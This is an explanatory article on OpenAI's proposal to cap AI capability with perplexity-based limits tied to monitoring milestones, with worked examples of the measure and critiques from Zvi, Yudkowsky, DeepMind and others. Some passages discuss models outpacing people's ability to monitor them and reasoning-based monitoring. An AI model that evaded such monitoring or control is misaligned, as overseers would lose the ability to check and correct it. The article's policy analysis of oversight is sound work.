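Thresholds based on threat models cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more general limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, is by the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman think that even an AI designed to do what people want could be hard to control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and they ask other leading developers to make the same commitment.

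The limits would rise as safeguards improved and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved. The proposal is in effect an if-then commitment that all developers would share, triggered by a measure of general ability rather than a particular dangerous skill.

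For that measure, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity* alongside other evaluations. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose a text continues with two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Together they had a probability of 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

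OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. For *n* tokens to which the model gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*.

The table shows the figures The Vanguard USA reports from OpenAI's tests on its internal code, and the perplexity each figure implies if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
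|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| The range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki (2026) had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. Surprising new abilities should therefore tend to appear as prediction improves. He also thinks AI could help discover better training methods as soon as 2027, so capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to monitor them. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until monitoring reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current systems that read a model's written reasoning.

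### Doubts about perplexity

Mint's *Explained* lists four problems with the measure that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model reads "cat" as a single token with a probability of 1/8, while another reads it letter by letter and gives each letter a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/8, but the first model has a perplexity of 8 and the second has 2. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests that developers may need to measure uncertainty per byte of text instead, which would remove this difference.

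Microsoft has already shown that a comparison is possible. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested a model on OpenAI's data and got a log-perplexity of 0.819, in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores can be compared because the two companies happen to divide text into tokens in the same way. If more companies used the measure, a developer that had the test data could also train on it and get a misleadingly low score, so an independent organisation would probably have to keep the data secret and run the tests.

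Another problem is that perplexity leaves out improvements made after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers. This is a serious gap. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible.)

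Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Pachocki could reply that he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Yudkowsky's objection, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, is harder to answer. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. A developer can still set a limit, but it can't tell whether dangerous abilities will appear before a model reaches it.

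His last doubt is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some text is unpredictable to any mind, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the lowest possible log-perplexity for OpenAI's data is 0.60. The fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. Small changes in the score could therefore represent larger gains in intelligence as the score nears its minimum, which makes it hard to choose a limit with a comfortable margin.

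In September, Pachocki wrote in an essay for OpenAI that an AI doesn't have to match or exceed every human ability to be very dangerous. If so, a single measure of general ability, such as perplexity, can't replace separate tests for hacking or biology. OpenAI says it wants to limit how far AI is ahead of people, but perplexity can't measure that, because it compares a model's predictions with a text and not with human performance. It would mainly be useful as a warning that a model is about to become more capable in ways nobody has tested for. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its scores, considers perplexity a natural thing to track and to limit.

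### Who would enforce a limit?

In a short comment, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair as long as the details are missing. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Diario TI adds that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies obey or what would happen to one that didn't.

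A safety limit that can be raised still constrains a developer if somebody else decides when to raise it. A railway may allow faster trains once it has better brakes, but trains must keep to the old speed limit until then. OpenAI acknowledges that applying its standards would take some judgement, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If each company makes that judgement about its own models, commercial pressure will push it to be lenient.

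Amodei proposed a stronger arrangement on the same day. Diario TI reports that he wants a law under which public agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block their training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. He regards OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure, but he doesn't think companies can regulate themselves. An agency would face the same ambiguous tests as Anthropic, but it would have no product to sell and could also make a careless competitor stop.
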